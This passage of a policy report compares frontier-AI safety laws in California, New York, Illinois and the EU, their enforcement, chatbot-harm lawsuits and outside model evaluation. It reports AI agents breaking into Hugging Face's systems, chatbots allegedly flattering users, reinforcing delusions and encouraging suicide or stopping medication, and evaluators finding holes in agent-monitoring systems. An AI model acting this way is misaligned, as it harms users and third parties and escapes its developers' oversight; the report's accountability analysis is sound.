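*S. 8828*, which amended New York's RAISE Act before it took effect, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both keep California's thresholds. The EU's AI Act reserves its stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
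|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same thresholds | All providers of general-purpose models; safety duties for those with systemic risk |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
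| **Audit duty** | None | None | Yearly independent audit | No yearly compliance audit; the code provides for external model evaluations, with exceptions |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general; Cal OES receives reports | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general; the state's emergency management agency receives reports | European Commission, through its AI Office |
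| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| **Private right to sue** | No suit for the penalty | None | None | None in the Act; companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission |
| **Start date** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 |

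The reporting deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so a company might argue that the period had not begun while it was still deciding what had happened. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred, so taking a long time to classify it internally is a weaker excuse for reporting late.

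New York's earlier text, in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026), allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a breach of its main safety duties, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) now has the lower limits shown in the table. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that can face one. The state laws do not define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a three-month breach could lead to a larger total. Under the EU rules, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million.

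New York gives its regulator more power. The new office, DIGIT, can write rules and require additional reports, for instance on what a company learned after an incident. A developer needs the office's agreement to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. The statement names three people who can answer the office's questions and, if the company is private, anyone who owns 5% or more of it. Operating without a statement is illegal, but the penalty of $1,000 a day is small for a company of this size.

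### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's note to clients (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

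The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read it on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including which senior staff are chosen to carry out the rules and how much power they have. An auditor could therefore examine whether a safety officer with formal power to stop a release has enough authority to do so in practice.

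Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. The emergency management agency and the attorney general can ask for access, but the act does not entitle them to the passages the company may redact. Permitted grounds for redaction include trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The company must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit.

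The law requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the audit can reveal where the company departs from it. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. A company that carefully follows weak rules could therefore receive a cleaner report than one that falls short of ambitious rules.

### The EU goes further

Unlike the American laws, the EU's rules impose a duty to manage risks. The Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A provider can therefore break the law by doing too little about a risk, even if it has described its efforts truthfully. All providers of general-purpose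 models must also keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

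The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of the three state laws gives a regulator comparable power over a model it considers unsafe. Someone who only uses an AI model has fewer options than a company that builds a product on somebody else's model. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), such a company can complain that the model's provider has breached its duties, but the general complaints tool does not cover those breaches.

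The EU has delayed much of the AI Act, but enforcement against model providers began on schedule on August 2, 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. High-risk systems are particular applications, such as tools for choosing job applicants, whereas the duties discussed here apply to the underlying models.

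### What regulators have enforced

By early December 2026, no authority had publicly announced a penalty against a frontier developer under any of these rules. The New York act and the main duties in Illinois have not started, so the record covers eleven months in California and four in the EU.

The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI was "confident" that it had complied with the act. The group argued that even if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. If a company's reading of an ambiguous passage in its framework always prevailed, the duty to comply would mean very little. Only a court case could settle how much weight that reading deserves.

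The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it has not publicly brought a case over the model. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project, a private group, could do no more than publish its evidence and press the state to act.

California acted more forcefully after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents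 involving its AI models*.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Its legal claims are public nuisance and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI objected that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

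Both reported grounds come from general laws that could apply to any business. Neither news report mentions a claim under SB 53. One likely reason is that the state's main complaint is about careless testing, and SB 53 contains no general duty to test with care. The attorney general could use SB 53 to challenge a false statement or a broken commitment in OpenAI's framework, but the older laws let him challenge the conduct more directly.

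Other American authorities have relied on powers that predate the new statutes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating whether products from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers endanger consumers, and Iowa's attorney general leads a coalition of 15 states seeking information from OpenAI. In *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, Reuters called the FTC inquiry the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents.

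In Europe, the AI Office used its new powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29. One group of requests covered model security, independent external evaluations, and post-release monitoring. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

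The other group went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. A request is only an early step, but it must state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model.

On September 11, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly over specific incidents. The Commission has not announced that it will use its recall power.

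Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations involved, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. A Commission official spoke instead of a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thought that an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine. Four months into enforcement, the Commission has asked questions and issued warnings, which is closer to the official's description.

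### Can the regulators check what they receive?

A disclosure law depends on someone competent reading the disclosures. Cal OES handles emergencies of all kinds and has put its AI reporting portal under its cybersecurity centre. It must review developers' incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power of its own to demand further documents or test a model. It can pass reports to other authorities, and the attorney general can investigate with a subpoena, as Bonta did, but this is a slow way to resolve a technical doubt about a quarterly summary.

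New York and Illinois charge large developers a share of the cost of running the scheme, so the regulator's budget for this work does not depend entirely on the legislature. California's SB 53 has no such charge. Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise but does not require it of the officials who read their reports. The New York and California laws do not require it of their regulators either.

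According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is working on secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models without relying only on what providers tell it, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. Until those environments are ready, it will depend heavily on the companies' own tests and on outside evaluators.

All of these authorities recruit from a small group of specialists whom AI companies also want. One contributor to a November 2026 report on SB 53 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, has since joined Cal OES, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has moved to OpenAI. Each new recruit can matter a lot to a small public office, which will struggle to match a frontier developer's salaries.

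### Transparency first, or safety standards now?

The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for the Californian approach. Ziosi and colleagues start from what they call an evidence dilemma, in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose their reasons, and checks the results.

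The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Anthropic's frequent revisions to its safety framework give this argument some support, since a statute that copied the framework at the start of 2026 would have needed repeated amendments that year to keep up.

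Critics reply that a law of this kind requires very little, because a developer can comply by being honest about an unsafe plan. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. A developer could announce that it will release a model despite a serious risk, explain why, and still comply fully with SB 53. Even an analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as very light-touch and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

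Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that SB 53 should not be the last step, and that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. They also point out that risks that recently seemed hypothetical, such as models breaking into outside databases, are now documented. This weakens the argument for waiting but doesn't settle what the rules should require. For example, a statutory duty to isolate and monitor dangerous tests would have addressed the July break-in, but officials would still have to decide how much isolation is enough.

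Outsiders cannot easily tell how much evidence the Californian system produces. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The first official count of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and SB 53 allows it to contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a security flaw could help an attacker. But researchers will learn little from a total alone, especially when the definition of an incident excludes so many events. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the companies involved, not from a statutory report.

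Lawmakers also have intermediate options. The EU combines a general duty to reduce serious risks with a code that experts can revise more easily than a statute, although the Commission has yet to show that it can enforce the duty. California could make a smaller correction. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and companies that SB 53 covers. The legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might later pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which only the legislature can widen.

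## Courts: liability for harm and what lawsuits can reach

California, New York and Illinois do not let injured people sue under their frontier AI laws, so a family that blames a chatbot for a death has to sue under tort law, the general law of civil wrongs. By December 2026, bereaved families, survivors of shootings and several states had sued AI companies, mostly OpenAI, over harm to users or third parties. No jury appears to have decided yet whether a developer is liable for a death in which its chatbot played a part.

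### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant in negligence must show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it by acting unreasonably, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. In product liability, the claimant must instead show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Strict product liability applies even to a careful maker, but courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

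Whether a company has a duty depends largely on what it could foresee. Millions of people talk to a general-purpose model about almost anything, so its developer can foresee that some users will be suicidal or violent, but usually not which ones. In lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

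*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that courts should relax the foreseeability test in claimants' favour. On this view, developers made AI agents opaque by choosing accuracy and efficiency over interpretability, so they should not benefit from the opacity. The argument works well when an agent does damage in a way nobody can explain. It helps less in the Florida cases, because even a fully interpretable model would not show the company what a user intends to do.

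To establish a breach, a claimant needs a standard of reasonable conduct, and the industry is too young to have a settled one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts consider what is reasonable, not only what is common practice. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. A developer therefore can't defend weak testing merely by showing that its rivals test no better. Kierans and colleagues also think that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, already have legal force through negligence law. This slightly overstates their force, since a court may treat such a standard as evidence but doesn't have to follow it.

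Plaintiffs can also use a company's own rules as evidence. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan for stopping her seizure medication over about 25 days. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Users cannot override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one for prescriptions. OpenAI has called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan used a model it has since discontinued.

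Causation is often the hardest step. A person who dies by suicide may have been ill for years, and a gunman makes his own decision to shoot. Claimants can use chat logs to prove what the model wrote, but not what the user would have done without it. In the Florida cases, OpenAI also argues that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If the gunman could have found the same facts with a search engine, it is hard to say that ChatGPT made the difference. Claimants have a better chance when they can show that a model encouraged someone or reinforced a delusion over many weeks.

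Courts readily recognise death and physical injury as damage, but they are less certain to recognise other harms. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims that an online gambling company had caused addiction, because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. A user who lost a job or a marriage during a delusion that a chatbot encouraged could face the same objection.

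### Is a chatbot a product?

Claimants prefer product liability because they may not have to prove carelessness, but the doctrine traditionally covers tangible products, not services. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Google argues that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs.

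The main ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. Google could be liable as a component maker because Garcia alleged that it had helped integrate its models into the app, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025).

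Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. The law firm Arnold & Porter, writing from the defence side in Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, considers the product question still open. National Law Review treats the ruling as having answered it. The judge did answer it, but only at an early stage, when she had to assume Garcia's factual claims were true, and other courts don't have to follow her.

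Companies can also invoke as defences Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, and the First Amendment, which protects speech. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing features that harmed a young user. The claimant had blamed features such as infinite scroll, not particular posts. The trial judge upheld the verdict in June and rejected the companies' defences because the harm came from design, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

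Claimants suing over chatbots benefit because the developer's own model writes the replies, so the developer can hardly blame another user for them. But courts will find it harder to judge a chatbot's design without judging its speech than they do with social media, which hurts claimants. Infinite scroll is easy to separate from the posts on the screen, whereas a chatbot's tendency to flatter people appears only in its words.

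The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so no court has yet applied it to a chatbot. It also compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it to claim compensation for a break-in.

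A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned it in early 2025. Europeans suing a developer for carelessness therefore still depend on national law, which varies by country.

### The cases in late 2026

| Case | Allegation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A companion chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Settlement in principle in January 2026, on confidential terms |
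| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, including *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or reinforced delusions | A California judge joined twelve suits in February; more have followed; no trial date is known |
| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | In April a federal judge let the suit continue alongside a state suit by the mother's estate |
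| *Gavalas v. Google* | Gemini encouraged a 36-year-old man's suicide | Google asked the court in May to dismiss the suit |
| Florida State University suits v. OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged or helped the gunman | OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss the amended suits |
| Tumbler Ridge suits v. OpenAI | Negligence over a user who killed eight people in British Columbia | A federal judge ordered the release of the chat logs on December 3 |

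The coordinated California cases are the largest group of lawsuits over suicide and delusions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, based on the claimants' motion. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Claimants across the group argue that OpenAI released a "sycophantic" model, one that tells people what they want to hear, without enough safety testing.

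In the *Gavalas* case, the family alleges that Google designed Gemini never to break character and to increase engagement through emotional dependency. Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan Gavalas that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*. Both accounts could be accurate, and a jury might then have to decide whether a reasonable design would have ended the conversation.

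On October 14, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Suits under consumer law avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation, because a state can usually win by proving deception, without proving why a particular person died.

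The settlement of *Garcia* and four related suits left the main legal questions unanswered. The defendants, who included Google and Character.AI's two founders, admitted no liability, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026). In Bovens's terms, the families obtained a consequence without a judgement, and the public never received the companies' explanation.

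The litigation may still have changed the product. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) reported that Character.AI changed its safety practices and barred children from its chatbots after Garcia sued. The lawyer Meetali Jain, who has brought many of these cases, told another family that publicity had not changed OpenAI's course but that a lawsuit could. The timing of Character.AI's changes supports this view, though politicians and the press were also putting pressure on the company.

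### How much a court can cost a developer

The largest known payment by an AI company in a lawsuit was over copyright, not safety. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to authors and publishers for nearly half a million books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The payment is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of California's SB 53. An EU fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would reach the same amount only for a company with a turnover of around $50 billion.

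Copyright law makes such sums possible. A court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and the owners could sue together. A family in a chatbot case has to prove its own loss and connect it to the model, so a developer could owe more for copying many works than for contributing to several deaths. The settlement shows that a lawsuit can cost a frontier developer far more than any of the new state penalties.

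### When the company cannot pay

Liability also deters harm, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. A developer usually knows its models better than a regulator does, which favours liability. But if the developer couldn't pay in full, or might never be sued, liability gives it too little reason to be careful.

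Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $40 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would cut the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million, so the developer should take it, and a company that had to pay for all the harm would. But if the company can pay at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, the precaution cuts its expected liability only from $50 million to $25 million. That saving is less than the $40 million price, so the company skips the precaution. The precaution is worth its price only to a company that could pay at least $80 billion.

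The chance of escaping a suit has the same effect. A company that could pay the full $100 billion, but had only a 50% chance of having to, would also save $25 million. A company with both problems would save only $12.5 million.

This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the company pays however careful it was. Negligence can give a stronger incentive. By the reasoning in the tugboat case, it is careless to refuse a $40 million precaution that saves $50 million. A company that bought the precaution would owe nothing, even if the disaster still happened. If the company can pay up to $50 billion, its expected liability is $50 million, so it would be worth spending $40 million to remove all of it.

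However, the court would have to learn that the precaution existed and work out what it would have achieved. A civil claimant would also have to prove causation, which normally means showing that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the disaster. A precaution that halves the risk would have prevented only half of such disasters, so the claimant would fail that test.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that it is generally better to use both liability and regulation than either alone. Regulators don't know enough about the risks to set exactly the right rules, but liability alone gives companies too little reason to take care if they couldn't pay the damages or might not be sued. For frontier AI, this suggests relying on courts mainly for harms like those in the chatbot cases, where the victim is known and the company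 can afford the damages. The threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company, even if it has insurance.

Nuclear power is the usual comparison. US law caps the industry's liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues observe that this helps victims get compensation quickly but does not limit the damage itself.

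### Evidence, delay and missing claimants

A claimant can sue without a regulator's permission. The Midas Project had to leave its complaint under SB 53 to the attorney general, but Garcia could take Character.AI to court herself. A successful claimant also receives compensation, whereas civil penalties normally go to the state.

Lawsuits can also force companies to reveal information. In discovery, the pretrial stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. British Columbia wants its Tumbler Ridge suit to stay in the United States partly because the main evidence is there, including OpenAI's internal review records, according to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026). Those records could show what the company's staff knew about the shooter before the attack.

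OpenAI fought to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret, citing Canadian privacy law and the police investigation. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release, with limited redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. Journalists had already published some of the conversations, and the order will let people check those reports against the logs.

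A lawsuit can make evidence public even if the claimant loses. Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its move towards a for-profit structure. A pre-trial ruling quoted an internal email and a private note by the company's co-founder Greg Brockman, and at the trial Zico Kolter testified about the safety committee's requests for delays. In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). The jury therefore did not decide whether the change of structure was wrong.

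Internal warnings can be particularly damaging in court, so a company may conclude that it is safer to write less down. In *Garcia*, the judge found it plausible that Google had known of a defect, because its employees had allegedly raised concerns about the technology in 2021. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the ruling came too early for Google to present evidence of how it had responded to those concerns.

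Courts can act quickly in an emergency. In April 2026, a woman who said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her asked a San Francisco court for help. Within about a week, the court ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order was easy to follow.

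Claims for damages take much longer. In February, the judge coordinated the twelve ChatGPT suits and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Ten days later, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model in several of the suits, from its consumer app. Any verdict will concern a product most customers can no longer use, though the court's reasoning could still apply to later models.

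British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed 30 new Tumbler Ridge suits in September on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Mediation might have compensated the families sooner, but the chat logs probably would not have become public. Many families reasonably prefer a quick private settlement, even though the public then learns less.

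Some harms have no obvious claimant. If a terrorist used several AI models to plan an attack, the victims might never find out which one had helped. If a developer tests a dangerous agent carelessly but nothing goes wrong, nobody can sue for negligence, however large the risk was, because nobody has suffered any damage. California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI partly avoids this problem, because the attorney general can sue on behalf of the public without finding an injured resident. The court has not yet decided whether careless testing of an AI model can count as a public nuisance.

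## Engineers, evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers

A medical board can discipline a careless doctor even if no patient was harmed, whereas a court generally can't award damages for negligence that hurt nobody. Doctors must pass exams and get a licence to practise, and they work under a code that other doctors help to write and enforce. The heaviest penalty is loss of the licence, which ends the doctor's career. Accountants who audit companies' books are in a similar position. Engineers who train frontier models don't need a licence, so an employer can dismiss a reckless engineer, but no professional body can stop a competitor from hiring that person.

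### A field without licences

When Mittelstadt published *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), at least 84 initiatives had issued ethical principles for AI, and many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics. He argued that AI development lacked four things that medicine had: a common aim, with a duty to put the patient first; a long history that had produced detailed norms; tested ways of turning principles into daily practice; and the ability to enforce those principles.

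Medicine's standards developed slowly. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, covered only professional conduct, and some of the most important later rules followed atrocities, such as the Nuremberg Code after the Nazis' experiments on people. Software engineering, which Mittelstadt considers the closest equivalent to AI development, had no licensing scheme and no settled standard of care. Its two largest professional associations had codes of ethics, but he found them short and theoretical. He also doubted that AI developers could easily copy medicine, because they come from many disciplines, work in large teams and may never learn how their decisions affected anyone.

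Most of this is still true in 2026. The new American state laws impose duties on companies, not on individual engineers. In September Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct, but Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it as a set of rules for the company's models (for instance, never to resist shutdown), not for the people who build them.

The biggest change is that several organisations now specialise in testing models and checking developers' safety arguments, but they have few agreed standards for their own work. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without saying what that means in practice. Anthropic has acknowledged that nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

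Auditing is at an even earlier stage. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. To reduce opposition to the bill, legislators later dropped the requirement. Audits in Illinois start in 2028, which gives auditors two years less to prepare than the California draft would have. Illinois requires auditors to have access to technical experts, a much looser test than the exams accountants must pass.

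### How an outside evaluation works

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the busiest evaluators and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

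An evaluation begins with an agreement on scope and access. When METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated AI research, Anthropic gave it five passages left out of the public version and a draft of its internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The reviewers then weighed the company's argument against this material and tried to mark each place where their conclusions depended on evidence the public can't see. The developer can usually ask for redactions before such a review is published.

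METR (2026) concluded in May that this part of the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR's later work supports that concern. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

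Some reviews are less critical. In March METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly. METR reviewed two versions of the report and explained how its reviews differed.

Other evaluators test a system directly. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking parts of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Companies can fix such weaknesses without agreeing with the evaluator about how dangerous their models are.

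### More access, more redactions

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrated on July 7 to 13, although the agents had been active before that. The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

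For its study of research speed at Anthropic, METR had much deeper access but faced much heavier redactions. From mid-August to late October, it saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae, Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful for its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

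His argument is reasonable, since a public explanation of how to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement, and METR admits that its researchers were unsure how to interpret some of the data. Experts outside the company normally hold one another accountable by checking the evidence, but only a handful of people could do so here.

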